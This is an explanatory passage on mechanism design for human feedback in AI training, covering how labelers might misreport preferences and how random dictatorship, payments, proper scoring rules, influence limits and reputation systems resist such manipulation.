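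If each labeler's share of the labels is the same on every question, the limiting case is a random dictatorship, which picks one person with fixed odds and does what they want. A developer can usually train a single model that has the same effect. Random dictatorship can be much worse than the best policy, for instance when a majority with a weak preference overrules a minority with a strong one. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied it to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, it lost only a limited fraction of the possible satisfaction. But on the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, it left some of them worse off than if the model had answered at random, as did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total satisfaction.

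### Ranks from reports and ranks from results

Suppose a developer gives more weight to labelers with a high credibility rank and calculates the rank from the labels themselves, perhaps from how often a person agrees with the majority. However elaborate the calculation, the procedure still turns people's reports into a policy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every procedure of that kind, so the ranks cannot prevent manipulation, and labelers can manipulate the ranks too.

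Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer nine yes-or-no questions about cutlery in the canteen and then one about plates. Each person's weight on the last question is the share of the first nine on which they sided with the majority. Ben doesn't care about cutlery, but he cares a lot about plates. He disagrees with Ana about them, and Carla has no opinion.

| Ben's answers about cutlery | Ben's weight | Ana's weight | Who decides about the plates |
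|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, outvoted on four | 5/9 | 7/9 | Ana |
| Copied from the expected majority | 9/9 | 7/9 | Ben |

Ben lies about the cutlery, where lying does him no harm, and gets his way on the plates, so the rank has rewarded him for hiding his opinions.

The guarantee for random dictatorships has a condition that rules this out. Wojtowicz and colleagues require the designer to fix the odds before any reports arrive, instead of estimating them from the reports. Labelers don't need to know the odds, as long as their reports can't change them.

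Da Silva's ranks are different because they depend on crashes and minutes, which the robot measures itself. The theorem applies to procedures that rely only on people's reports, so it doesn't prove that these ranks must fail. They may still fail, though, because Leo can slant his critiques in trade-off rounds without losing rank. And if he says he hates being driven fast, counting crashes won't show whether he is exaggerating.

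A designer could base ranks on results and still keep the guarantee. Candidates would first answer test questions with known answers, such as which of two recorded drives ended in a crash. The designer would set their ranks from the scores, freeze the ranks, and use them as the odds in a random dictatorship. The test answers don't train the robot, so people who want influence over it do best to answer as accurately as they can. Their later reports can't change their odds, so they have no reason to lie in those either.

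This design still has the same worst-case losses as any random dictatorship. It would also give people who predict crashes well more say over how gentle the ride should be, and there is no obvious reason they should have it.

### Paying for honest feedback

The designer can also use money to get around the theorem. If everyone would rather keep their money, the designer knows something about their preferences and can set charges that make lying unattractive.

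In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The company maximises the total value to all the groups, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the company charges the groups nothing, a group can almost always gain by lying. A group that likes some outputs more than others, but sees at least a little value in all of them, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite output, whatever the other groups report.

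To prevent this, Sun and colleagues charge each group for the loss its participation causes the others. This is a form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool in auction design. Suppose two hospitals will share one of two versions of a model. For simplicity, this example leaves out the penalty. The values are in thousands of dollars.

| | Children's hospital | Cancer hospital | Total |
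|---|---|---|---|
| Value of version A | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Value of version B | 2 | 5 | 7 |

If the hospitals report honestly, the company trains version A. The cancer hospital gets 3 from this version but would have got 5 if it were the only customer, so the children's hospital pays the difference of 2 and is left with 4. The cancer hospital pays nothing, because the children's hospital would have chosen version A anyway.

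Now suppose the cancer hospital claims that version B is worth 8 to it. The reported total for B rises to 10, so the company trains B. The cancer hospital gains its true value of 5, but it must pay 4, the amount the children's hospital loses by the change. That leaves it with 1, compared with 3 if it had been honest. Sun and colleagues proved that honesty is best for every group whatever the others report, and that an honest group never ends up with a net loss.

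They tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. In one test, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Each could overstate its size or exaggerate its differences from the other group. Either lie helped the group that told it when there were no charges, but with charges, honesty gave the best result in every case they tried. The test confirms that the incentives work as calculated, but because no people took part, it gives no evidence about whether real groups would understand them.

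Calculating the charges exactly takes a lot of computation, because for each group the company has to train an extra model that leaves it out, to see what the others lost. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can look for the best alternative among versions it saved during the main training run, which needs no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can train the extra models for a shorter time, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges, meaning the company has to pay a group.

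Labelers usually expect to be paid rather than charged. A developer could therefore offer each labeler a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. Adding money to a group's payment preserves the incentive to report honestly as long as the amount doesn't depend on that group's own report. The researchers proved that, for common training penalties, no other kind of adjustment preserves this incentive, so a developer who wants the same guarantee has little freedom to design a simpler payment.

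In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask labelers to give each candidate answer a probability that shows how much they like it, instead of picking one answer. The developer combines these probabilities into a group opinion. Labelers want the group opinion to be close to their own, and might overstate their probabilities to pull it towards them. To prevent this, the scheme imposes a cost on each labeler, set so that they do best by reporting their true probabilities. Like Hao and Duan, Park, Liu and colleagues assume that labelers don't care directly about what the finished model does, so the guarantee is weaker for those who do.

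Neither scheme deals with labelers who don't bother to read the answers. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan treat both effort and honesty as part of each annotator's strategy. They propose a framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, for labelers who compare pairs of answers. One of their goals, Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, seems aimed at the situation where Ana and Ben both collect their bonus by giving every load a 10. They hope to prove that the framework meets this goal and two others.

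| Scheme | What people report | What the money is for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A reward model and the size of their group | A charge for the loss they cause the others | Proof, and tests with simulated groups |
| Park and colleagues | A probability for each candidate answer | A cost that makes the true probabilities the best report | Proof |
| Manyika and colleagues | Which of two answers is better | An incentive for both effort and honesty | Proofs still to come |

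Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real settings. Volunteers may refuse to pay to give feedback. Charges also give more influence to people with more money. If the cancer hospital valued version B at 12 because it had a larger budget, rather than because its patients needed it more, it could pay the charge of 4 and get its way without lying.

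## Labelers who want weight: ranking people by the accuracy of their feedback

Medians, lotteries and charges are meant for labelers who care what the trained machine does. Influence-seeking evaluators care only about how much weight their feedback gets. A well-designed credibility rank can make honesty their best choice without charging anyone, as long as the designer later learns the right answers.

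### Rating people when nobody knows the answer

Many systems rate labelers without knowing the correct answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene worked out a standard method for estimating observers' error rates from their reports alone. A program first assumes that everybody is equally reliable and estimates how likely each answer is to be right. It then raises its reliability estimates for people who gave the likely answers, lowers them for everybody else, and repeats both steps. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM.

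EM measures agreement, which is a good sign of accuracy when people make independent mistakes and report honestly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) shows how a labeler can take advantage of this. Suppose a program asks Ana, Ben and Carla whether a load of dishes came out clean, and assumes each is right 70% of the time. Ben knows the other two will say yes.

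| Ben's report | Program's estimate that the load is clean | Program's estimate that Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93% | 93% |
| No | 70% | 30% |

Ben gets much more credit for saying yes, even if he has just seen the dirty plates. His false report also makes the program more confident in the wrong answer.

Hao and Duan prove that EM can side with a wrong majority forever. In their example, one worker is always right and all the others always give the opposite answer. This is a harsh test, since no method could tell which side was right from the reports alone, and the remedy is to check some of the answers.

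### Weights that depend on revealed answers

Hao and Duan consider a navigation app, such as Waze, that asks drivers about traffic and fine-tunes a language model on their reports. Training runs in rounds, perhaps one a week, and each round has three stages.

1. The platform sends every worker the same questions, each with two candidate answers. One question might be whether Route A was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 in the afternoon. Workers report the probability that the first answer is right.
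2. The platform averages the reports, counting each in proportion to the worker's weight, and trains the model on the averages.
3. The truth arrives, for example from the nearly 40,000 traffic detectors in California's roads, and the platform updates every weight.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the update is

*w* := *w*(1 − α × mean squared error).

The error on each question is the difference between the worker's report and the true answer, which is 1 or 0. The step size α sets how fast weights change. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a multiplicative weight update.

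The choice of squared error matters because a rule can reward accuracy and still encourage lying. In an example from Hao and Duan, a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the expected weight for a worker who believes the probability is 0.6.

| Report | Expected weight under the threshold rule | Expected weight under squared error (α = 0.1) |
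|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the honest report | 0.3 | 0.976 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.972 |

Under the threshold rule, the worker doubles their expected weight by exaggerating. With squared error, which is Brier's penalty and a proper scoring rule, their expected weight is highest when they report what they believe. A worker's weight is the product of all their multipliers so far, so a lie lowers their expected weight in every later round. Hao and Duan conclude that honesty gives the largest total over all of training.

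Small changes to the rule can mean that honest reporting is no longer a worker's best strategy. Hedge, another standard method for combining advisers, multiplies the weight by e^(−α × squared error). For small α this is nearly the same multiplier, but the rule is no longer proper. At α = 0.1, a worker who believes 0.6 does best by reporting 0.605.

Taking the median helps against labelers who care about the outcome, but it works badly with labelers who want weight. Hao and Duan (2024) considered a platform that follows the median report, where each worker wants their own report to be the one followed. Each worker then tries to match the others, so any number they all report is an equilibrium, whatever they believe.

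### How close the system gets to its best labeler

Honest reports are useful only if the platform learns whom to trust. Researchers measure this by regret, which here is the system's total squared error minus that of the best single worker, who can be identified only at the end. If regret grows like √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to *T*, the system may never match the best worker's accuracy.

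Hao and Duan prove a √*T* bound by tracking the total weight of all *N* workers. Let *L** be the best worker's total error and *L* the sum of each round's weighted average error.

1. The final total weight is at least the best worker's weight. That worker loses little each round, and the logarithm of their final weight is at least −α*L** − α²*T*.
2. When the workers who hold most of the weight make mistakes, the total weight falls quickly. Its logarithm starts at ln *N* and ends no higher than ln *N* − α*L* + α²*T*/8.
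3. The lower limit can't be above the upper one, so *L* − *L** is at most ln *N*/α + 9α*T*/8.
4. The squared error of an averaged report is never larger than the average of the squared errors. The system's regret therefore has the same limit.

A large α makes the first term in step 3 small and the second large. The best compromise is α = (2/3)√(2 ln *N*/*T*), which limits regret to

3√(*T* ln *N*/2).

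With five workers and 500 rounds, α is about 0.053 and the limit is about 60, or 0.12 per round. With 50,000 rounds, the limit would be 0.012 per round.

A system that ignored everybody and always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 per round, so its regret per round could never exceed 0.25. With five workers, Hao and Duan's limit drops below that only after about 116 rounds, or more than two years at one round a week. The guarantee is useful for a long series of quick checks, but it has almost no value for a short training project.

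### Newcomers and hard questions

People join and leave during training. Hao and Duan prove that a newcomer who is more accurate than a veteran, with an average squared error lower by Δ, overtakes the veteran in expected weight within

ln(veteran's weight / newcomer's weight) / (αΔ)

rounds, rounded up. They describe this as quick, because even a large head start enters only through its logarithm. But suppose the veteran has ten times the newcomer's weight and Δ is 0.1. With five workers and 500 rounds in total, the limit is 431 rounds, so the newcomer might not catch up until training was nearly over.

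The result assumes that newcomers start with less weight than the veteran, and the platform has to make sure they do. Weights never rise under this rule. An excellent worker's weight, with an average squared error of 0.1, would fall from 1 to about 0.07 over 500 rounds. If newcomers started at 1, that worker could regain full weight by signing up under a new name. If workers could skip a round without penalty, they would also keep more weight by skipping it than by answering honestly.

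The rule is fair only if everyone answers the same questions. Suppose Ana gets easy questions and is 95% sure of her answers, while Ben gets hard ones and is 60% sure of his. Both are honest, and both are right as often as they expect to be. With α = 0.05 and one question a round, Ana's weight should be about 0.79 after 100 rounds and Ben's about 0.30. Hao and Duan leave for future work the case where labelers see different questions. Until somebody solves it, a developer who sends the hardest prompts to the best labelers should not rank them this way.

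### Tests with simulated workers and radio signals

Hao and Duan tried the rule on five simulated workers who answered 20 questions a round. One was always within 0.1 of the truth, while the others missed by about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. After 500 rounds, the accurate worker had more than 90% of the total weight.

This was an easy test because the other four workers did no better than someone who answers 0.5 to everything, and so always misses by 0.5. Real labelers are likely to be closer in accuracy. If two of them have average squared errors of 0.20 and 0.22, the better one has only about 1.7 times the other's weight after 500 rounds at the same step size.

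A second test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Hao and Duan fine-tuned it to judge whether a radio channel was busy, using reports based on real radio measurements. The test ran for 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. They counted how often the fine-tuned model was right where the original GPT-2 was wrong. Their rule did better than the five alternatives they tried, and the median came second. This measure leaves out questions that the original model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong, so it may overstate the improvement.

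Hedge did badly in both tests, which Hao and Duan attribute to dishonest reports. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how little a worker gains by lying under Hedge. In the simulations with 50 workers, Hao and Duan gave Hedge the same step size as their own rule. For 500 rounds that would be about 0.083, and a worker who believed 0.6 would do best to report 0.604. Longer training makes both the step size and the best lie smaller, so Hedge's average regret should also approach zero. The poor results probably come from simulated workers who lied by more than was in their interest. No people took part in either test, so neither shows whether real labelers would notice such incentives.

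### Weight and share of the weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) proved an earlier version of the honesty result in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, which models experts who want as much weight as possible after each round. Their motivating example was FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined election polls and published ratings of the pollsters. They proved that experts have no reason to lie under a multiplicative update if and only if the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. One of their examples is the squared-error rule that Hao and Duan use. They also showed that under a proper scoring rule, a group of experts can't increase its combined weight by agreeing to lie.

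FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose one expert believes the probability of an event is 0.49 and another is certain it will happen, so their average belief is 0.745. Under absolute error, anyone who thinks an event is even slightly less likely than not does best to report 0, so the system receives a 0 and a 1 and has to break a tie. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that if the designer also judges the system by absolute error, then under mild technical conditions no method has an average regret that shrinks to zero when experts are selfish.

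Both models assume that people care about the size of their weight, but a labeler's influence depends on their share of the total. If the platform doubled everybody's weight, nobody would have more influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) make this objection to Roughgarden and Schrijvers in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, and it applies equally to Hao and Duan.

Under squared error, honest reporting does not quite maximize a labeler's expected share of the total weight. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have equal weights and α is 0.1. Ana and Carla report 0, while Ben thinks the event has a probability of 0.5. If the event happens, Ana and Carla lose weight, so Ben's remaining weight makes up a larger share. He therefore cares a little more about being right in that case, and his best report is 0.508. This raises his expected share by less than two millionths, so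 a real labeler would hardly bother, but the proof that honest reporting is optimal no longer holds.

Freeman and colleagues repair it with the Weighted-Score Update, which compares each person with the group:

share := share × (1 − α(own error − weighted average error)).

In effect, everyone bets a fraction α of their share on being more accurate than the rest. The winners gain what the losers lose, so the shares always add up to 1. When Ben honestly reports 0.5, his share rises from 33.3% to 35.0% if the event happens and falls to 32.8% if it doesn't. His report affects his new share only through his own squared error, multiplied by a number he can't change in that round, so reporting honestly gives him the largest expected share.

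The regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *N*), slightly less than Hao and Duan's limit, so the better incentive does not weaken the guarantee. Accurate people can also gain share under this rule, which gives them a reason to answer questions instead of skipping them.

Freeman and colleagues tested the Weighted-Score Update on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight competition. More than 15,000 people took part in the 2018–2019 season, and 302 of them forecast all 267 games. The update did almost exactly as well as the ordinary multiplicative update, and Hedge did better than both. Every method received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm that lying would do under the other two rules.

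### People who plan ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update, honesty is the best strategy for people who care only about their share after the next round. Someone who looks further ahead can sometimes gain by lying. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, an expert believes the probability of an event is 0.7, a rival reports 0.4, and the expert expects to beat the rival in the following round too. Unless the step size is very small, the expert does slightly better by reporting 0.699 now. A share that is already large has less room to grow, so an expert who expects to win later reduces the risk to their share now by moving slightly towards the rival's report.

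The gains in their examples are negligible. A contest with one prize at the end might still make people strategize, so Freeman and colleagues proposed a method based on lotteries. They proved that it keeps far-sighted experts honest, but they didn't prove that its average regret shrinks to zero.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, designed a similar lottery and proved both. Before each round, a program goes back over every past question and picks one expert at random for each. That expert gets a bad mark with probability

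1/2 + (squared error)/4.

The program then follows the expert with the fewest bad marks. Suppose it picks Ben for a question where he believed the probability was 0.6. His chance of a bad mark is 56% if he honestly reported 0.6 and 57% if he reported 0.8. A bad mark never helps him, and each question has a separate lottery. He therefore does best by being honest on every question, however far ahead he plans.

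This method learns more slowly because it uses only one person's accuracy on each question. Its regret grows like √(*TN*) times a logarithm of *T*, while the Weighted-Score Update's grows like √(*T* ln *N*). For 40 labelers, √*N* is about 6.3 and √(ln *N*) is about 1.9. People gain little by planning ahead in the known examples, so the Weighted-Score Update looks like the better choice for most training projects. Freeman and colleagues say much the same about their own lottery.

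The proof also assumes that experts see no connection between rounds, as does Hao and Duan's argument. This is doubtful for people who judge the same chatbot week after week, since they can learn something about the next answer from a surprising one. If a chipped plate today meant harder questions to come, Ben would expect to lose weight quickly after a chip, so he would care less about having predicted the chip.

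### Asking one person at a time

So far every labeler has answered every question, which is expensive. But a designer who asks only one labeler in a round learns nothing from that round about how accurate the others are.

Freeman and colleagues handle this by dividing a person's error by their chance of being asked. If the designer asks Ben 5% of the time and his squared error is 0.2, the program records an error of 4 when it asks him and 0 when it doesn't. The average is still 0.2, so Ben still has an incentive to be honest. The designer also has to choose someone completely at random now and then, or these corrected errors could become enormous. The drawback is that regret grows like *T* to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2.

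Komiyama and colleagues reach about the same rate for people who plan ahead. Their program sets aside some questions for learning, puts each to a random person, and counts only those answers in the lottery. With 40 labelers and 40,000 questions, it would set aside about one question in ten. The researchers suspect no exactly honest method can improve on the 2/3.

Hao and Duan report √*T* regret when only one worker answers per round, but they assume that workers care about their absolute weight rather than their share of the total. In their simulation of this setting, the accurate worker's share of the weight reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. When every worker answered in each round, it reached more than 90% after 500.

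### What the check has to reveal

All these methods need a truth that arrives later and doesn't depend on the labelers. In Hao and Duan's 2024 paper, it comes from customers, who try the trained model and reveal which answer they prefer. In 2026, Hao and Duan used traffic and radio channels, where instruments record what happened, and they note that ordinary crowd work has no such check.

The change matters because a labeler who wants weight will predict whatever the check will show. If the check is what customers prefer, and customers like flattery, a labeler who spots an error in a flattering answer still does best to predict that customers will prefer it. The rule makes labelers honest about what they expect customers to like, but the designer may have wanted to know which answer was correct.

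Random errors in the check do less damage to honesty. If one record in ten is wrong, a worker who is 90% sure a road is congested expects the record to show congestion 82% of the time, and so reports 0.82. Hao and Duan prove that if records are wrong with probability at most ε, nobody gains by shifting their report by more than ε. But their upper bound on average regret rises by 2ε. With one error in ten, the increase is 0.2, nearly as much as the 0.25 a system would lose by always answering 0.5.

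Hao and Duan also want the platform to find the most accurate worker and let the others' weights shrink towards zero. That makes sense for traffic reports, but a rule that gradually moves all the weight to one person can't produce a robot that keeps something of both Maya's and Leo's styles.

### A labeler who wants his own method copied

The other condition is that labelers don't care what the machine learns. Someone who wants weight only to steer the machine has a reason to lie, even under Hao and Duan's rule.

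Suppose Ben is one of many labelers at a large canteen company, and he taught its robot to leave gaps when loading dishwashers. In each of 500 rounds, the robot loads one dishwasher tightly and another with gaps. The labelers report the probability that the load with gaps will come out cleaner, and an inspection later shows whether it did. Ben and the other labelers all believe the probability is 0.6 in every round, and the others report 0.6. The company trains the robot on the weighted average of the reports, so a higher average makes the robot more likely to leave gaps. The company updates the weights by Hao and Duan's rule with α = 0.05.

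If Ben wants only weight, he reports 0.6. Suppose instead that he wants his method copied, whether or not it is better. By reporting 0.74 in the first round, he raises the average immediately and can expect to lose only about 0.1% of his weight compared with an honest colleague. A bigger lie would reduce his later influence, so he holds back at first and lies more as the end approaches.

| What Ben wants | Best report in round 1 | Best report in round 251 | Rounds in which he claims certainty |
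|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| His method copied | 0.74 | 0.81 | The last 86 |
| His method copied, and pay for his weight | 0.62 | 0.64 | The last 19 |

These figures were calculated for this report. In the last row, the company also pays Ben each round in proportion to his weight relative to his colleagues'. He values this pay as much as changing his own report from 0 to 1. The pay makes him behave more like someone who wants only weight, but he still lies a little from the start and without restraint at the end.

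The weights restrain Ben, since without them he would claim certainty in all 500 rounds. But the proof of honesty fails from the first round, and so does the guarantee of low regret, which compares the system with people's real beliefs. One Ben among 40 labelers would barely change the averages. If most of the 40 had taught the robot to leave gaps and wanted it to keep doing so, they would skew their reports in the same direction and lose little weight relative to one another.

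## The influence limiter: bounding the harm a dishonest rater can do

Under Hao and Duan's rule, Ben skews his reports because he wants his method copied, and their guarantee doesn't cover the harm he does. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, assume that some raters will lie and limit the damage they can do. They study recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to suggest films, books or websites to others. Sellers have an obvious reason to cheat these systems, and a side market for high ratings grew up around Digg, a site that recommended articles.

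### Credit for moving a prediction

The system predicts whether a particular user, the target, will like an item. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each may move the prediction. When the target later rates the item, the system works out how much each rating raised or lowered the prediction's error, and credits or penalizes the rater by that amount. Traders who bet on future events in a prediction market gain and lose in much the same way.

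Suppose the target is the canteen's manager, who will inspect a load of dishes and approve it (1) or reject it (0). The prediction is the probability of approval. In this case the manager approves.

| | Prediction | Squared error | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any ratings | 0.50 | 0.25 | – |
| After Ana's rating | 0.70 | 0.09 | Ana: +0.16 |
| After Ben's rating | 0.60 | 0.16 | Ben: −0.07 |

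The credits add up to 0.09, the total fall in error. Taking the ratings in order therefore avoids the attribution problem that da Silva's robot has when both parents critique the same drive. Someone who repeats what Ana has already said doesn't move the prediction and earns no credit, so copying her under a false name is pointless. But credit depends on timing. If Ana and Ben both know that the load is clean, whoever rates it first gets all the credit.

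### How the limit works

A rater's credit is a small starting allowance, plus what they have earned and minus what they have lost so far. Resnick and Sami limit the harm a rater can do on the next item to the amount of that rater's credit. The system can do this by moving the prediction only a fraction of the way towards the value the rating implies. The fraction equals the rater's credit, up to a maximum of 1.

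Say the prediction stands at 0.50, Ben's rating argues for 0.80, and his credit is 0.1. The prediction moves a tenth of the distance, to

0.50 + 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.53.

| Manager's verdict | Error before Ben's rating | Without the limit (0.80) | With the limit (0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.25 | 0.04, a gain of 0.21 | 0.2209, a gain of 0.0291 |
| Rejects | 0.25 | 0.64, a loss of 0.39 | 0.2809, a loss of 0.0309 |

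The limit removes about 92% of the possible loss and 86% of the possible gain. It also keeps the harm Ben can do within his credit. Because squared error curves upwards, a tenth of a move adds at most a tenth of the error that the whole move would add. A whole move can add at most 1, so Ben can add at most 0.1.

Whether a rater gains more credit by being honest depends on how the system calculates it. Suppose Ben believes the probability is 0.80. If the system credits him with the actual change in error, he expects about 0.017 for an honest rating. Claiming to be certain would move the prediction to 0.55, closer to what he believes, and he would expect 0.0275. The system can remove this incentive by scoring his full claim and crediting him with a tenth of the result. He then expects 0.009 for honesty and 0.005 for claiming certainty. This method never credits him with more than his rating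 actually reduced the error, so the limit on harm still holds.

### Total damage and the cost to honest raters

The designer chooses *n*, the number of false identities the system has to withstand, and *c*, the total damage it can tolerate. Each identity starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*. It can do only as much harm as the good it has already done plus its allowance, so *n* false identities together can do at most *c* of net damage. Resnick and Sami prove this under mild technical assumptions about the attack, and the result holds however many of the other raters are honest. An attacker can't gain credit overall by having one identity worsen a prediction and another then correct it, because the first loses at least as much credit as the second gains.

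They also argue that an influence-seeking rater does best by being honest, since more accurate predictions bring more credit. An outcome-seeking rater can still build up credit and use it to sway a decision. For example, Ben could rate a hundred ordinary loads accurately, then lie about the one that will decide which method the canteen adopts. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the net damage over all items. A fixed limit on every rating would prevent large lies, but it would also stop good raters from ever gaining more influence. If mistakes matter more on some items, the designer should count errors on those items more heavily.

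Honest newcomers also start with almost no influence, so the system discards some of their information. Resnick and Sami proved that the total discarded from each honest rater, across all items, is at most of order log(*n*/*c*).

The logarithm arises because credit compounds. Suppose *c* is 1, the error of one completely wrong prediction, and *n* is 1,000, so Ana starts with a credit of 0.001. She rates loads whose current prediction is 0.50, argues for either 0.80 or 0.20, and is right 80% of the time. Under the bookkeeping that scores her full claim, her credit rises by 21% each time she is right and falls by 39% each time she is wrong, so it grows by about 5.5% per rating on average. She typically needs about 130 ratings to reach full influence. Protecting the system against 2,000 false identities instead of 1,000 would add only about 13 ratings, but protecting it against a million would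 double the total to about 260. That delay matters less on a site with thousands of ratings per person than in a training project where each labeler judges a few hundred answers.

### Why no scheme can resist unlimited identities

Resnick and Sami proved a matching lower bound on this loss of information. Any system that limits the damage from *n* identities to *c* must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(*n*/*c*) from each genuine rater.

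The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 false identities each guess whether the manager will approve a load, about one of them will get the first ten right. Among a million, about one will get the first twenty right. An expert with the same record is indistinguishable from a lucky guesser, so the system has to limit the expert's influence until the record is too long for luck to explain. With unlimited identities, some will have a perfect record of any length, so the system has to ignore everyone, including the experts. That prevents any harm but makes the ratings useless. Under the influence limiter, the allowance *c*/*n* shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and a rater with no credit can't earn any because it can't move a prediction.

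The number of false identities, or sybils, that an attacker can create therefore depends in practice on their cost. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a reputation system in marketplaces where software agents trade, shows how cheap sybils can be under simple rules. Suppose the smallest possible payment is one cent.

| How the marketplace ranks a seller | How an attacker reaches the top | Cost |
|---|---|---|
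| By the number of different buyers | 1,000 fake buyers each pay the attacker's own business | $10 |
| By the number of buyers who also use sellers you know | Each fake buyer also pays one of those sellers | $20 |
| By how much those buyers spend | One fake buyer pays a seller you know, then makes a huge payment to the attacker's business | 2 cents |

The last attack costs very little because the attacker gets the huge payment back. Under the influence limiter, raters can't earn credit by making payments or adding identities, and a false identity has to improve some predictions before it can do much harm to others. But the designer still has to choose *n*, and needs identity checks or fees to keep attackers from exceeding it.

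### Damage that works through other people's ratings

The limiter penalises raters only for the immediate effect of their ratings. A dishonest rating can do more harm if it misleads the people who rate next, and the limiter penalises them for that harm instead.

Suppose Ana and Ben each secretly see one of two coins, which come up tails two times in three, and the system has to predict whether the coins match. The probability starts at 5/9, or 0.556. Ben sees tails, so he should raise it to 0.667, but he lowers it to 0.333, as if he had seen heads. Ana believes him and combines his report with what she sees. To keep the arithmetic simple, both have enough credit to move the prediction all the way to the value they report.

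| | Ana sees tails (the coins match) | Ana sees heads (they differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the start | 0.198 | 0.309 |
| Error after Ben's lie | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Ana's prediction | 0 | 1 |
| Error after Ana's rating | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's credit | −0.247 | +0.198 |
| Ana's credit | −0.556 | −0.889 |

The final prediction is completely wrong in both cases, though it would have been completely right if Ben had been honest. Ana takes most of the penalty, and Ben earns credit when the coins differ. He can also come back, perhaps under another name, and correct the prediction he spoiled, which earns him another 1. His expected total is then about 0.90, compared with 0.012 if he tells the truth at the start.

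Economists call this bluffing, a known problem in prediction markets. *Non-myopic strategies in prediction markets* (Dimitrov and Sami, 2008) considers two traders with partial information in a market that pays people for improving a forecast's logarithmic score. It proves that, except in special cases, it is not an equilibrium for both to make whichever trade looks best at the moment. The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* quotes Sami as saying that bluffing could be profitable "quite widely". Dimitrov and Sami's remedy is to charge for later trades, so that a trader who bluffs now earns less by correcting the error afterwards. Chen and colleagues showed that when later trades count for less and trading can continue forever, the price converges to the one that reflects everybody's information.

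Whether traders have reason to bluff depends on how their signals are related. Chen and colleagues found that honest trading is the only equilibrium when the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the outcome, one trader's signal tells you nothing more about the other's. The coins are not conditionally independent, because if you know they match, seeing one reveals the other. Ana's and Ben's signals would be conditionally independent if they inspected the same load and each made their own random mistakes, but not if both tended to miss the same kind of dirt.

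Recommender systems are more exposed to bluffing than markets are. A human trader may recognise a bluff, but a recommender applies a known formula to the ratings, so an attacker can work out in advance how one false rating will change the effect of the next. Resnick and Sami left this problem for future work. Da Silva's scheme has a similar weakness, because Leo's critique of one manoeuvre can change which manoeuvres the robot tries next and which critiques Maya then gives.

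### A system that tracks trust between pairs

The influence limiter scores raters by how well they help predict one target. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a system meant to protect many users at once, even if most of the others are malicious. At each step, a user can interact with something, such as a merchant or a film, and the system decides whether the user should accept or decline. The user's payoff is between −1 and 1 for accepting and 0 for declining. The user then reports the payoff. Some users report honestly, but the system isn't told which.

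Christiano's 2014 preprint of the same title describes the protocol in detail. It has no single credibility rank for each person. It keeps a table with a number *P* for every pair, giving the probability that the two should interact. Everybody starts at 1, so the system trusts all pairs at first. After each interaction, a learning program suggests two adjustments for each pair, join (*J*) and cut (*C*), and the system computes

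new *P* = *P* − *C* × *P* + *J* × (1 − *P*).

If *P* is 0.6, *J* is 0.1 and *C* is 0.05, the new value is 0.6 − 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.61. Repeating the same adjustments would move the value towards *J*/(*J* + *C*), or 0.67. A simpler version in Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), uses this final value straight away.

The way the protocol chooses its adjustments protects every group made up of honest users and the merchants who treat them well. If the users in such a group were doing much worse than they could by dealing only with those merchants, a fixed adjustment that joined the pairs inside the group and cut its members' links to everyone else would improve the results. But the learning program is designed so that no fixed adjustment of this kind, applied throughout, could have done much better than the adjustments it made. So no such group can be doing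 much worse than it would on its own. Forty users can form over a trillion groups, too many to check one by one, so Christiano's program works with estimates of how likely each pair is to belong together.

In the 2014 version, each dishonest user can do the honest users a total harm of at most order *k*^(2/3), where *k* is the average number of interactions per user. With eight times as many interactions, this limit is only four times as high, so the limit per interaction halves. No protocol can reduce the harm below order *k*^(1/2), because the honest users need that much experience to identify the dishonest ones.

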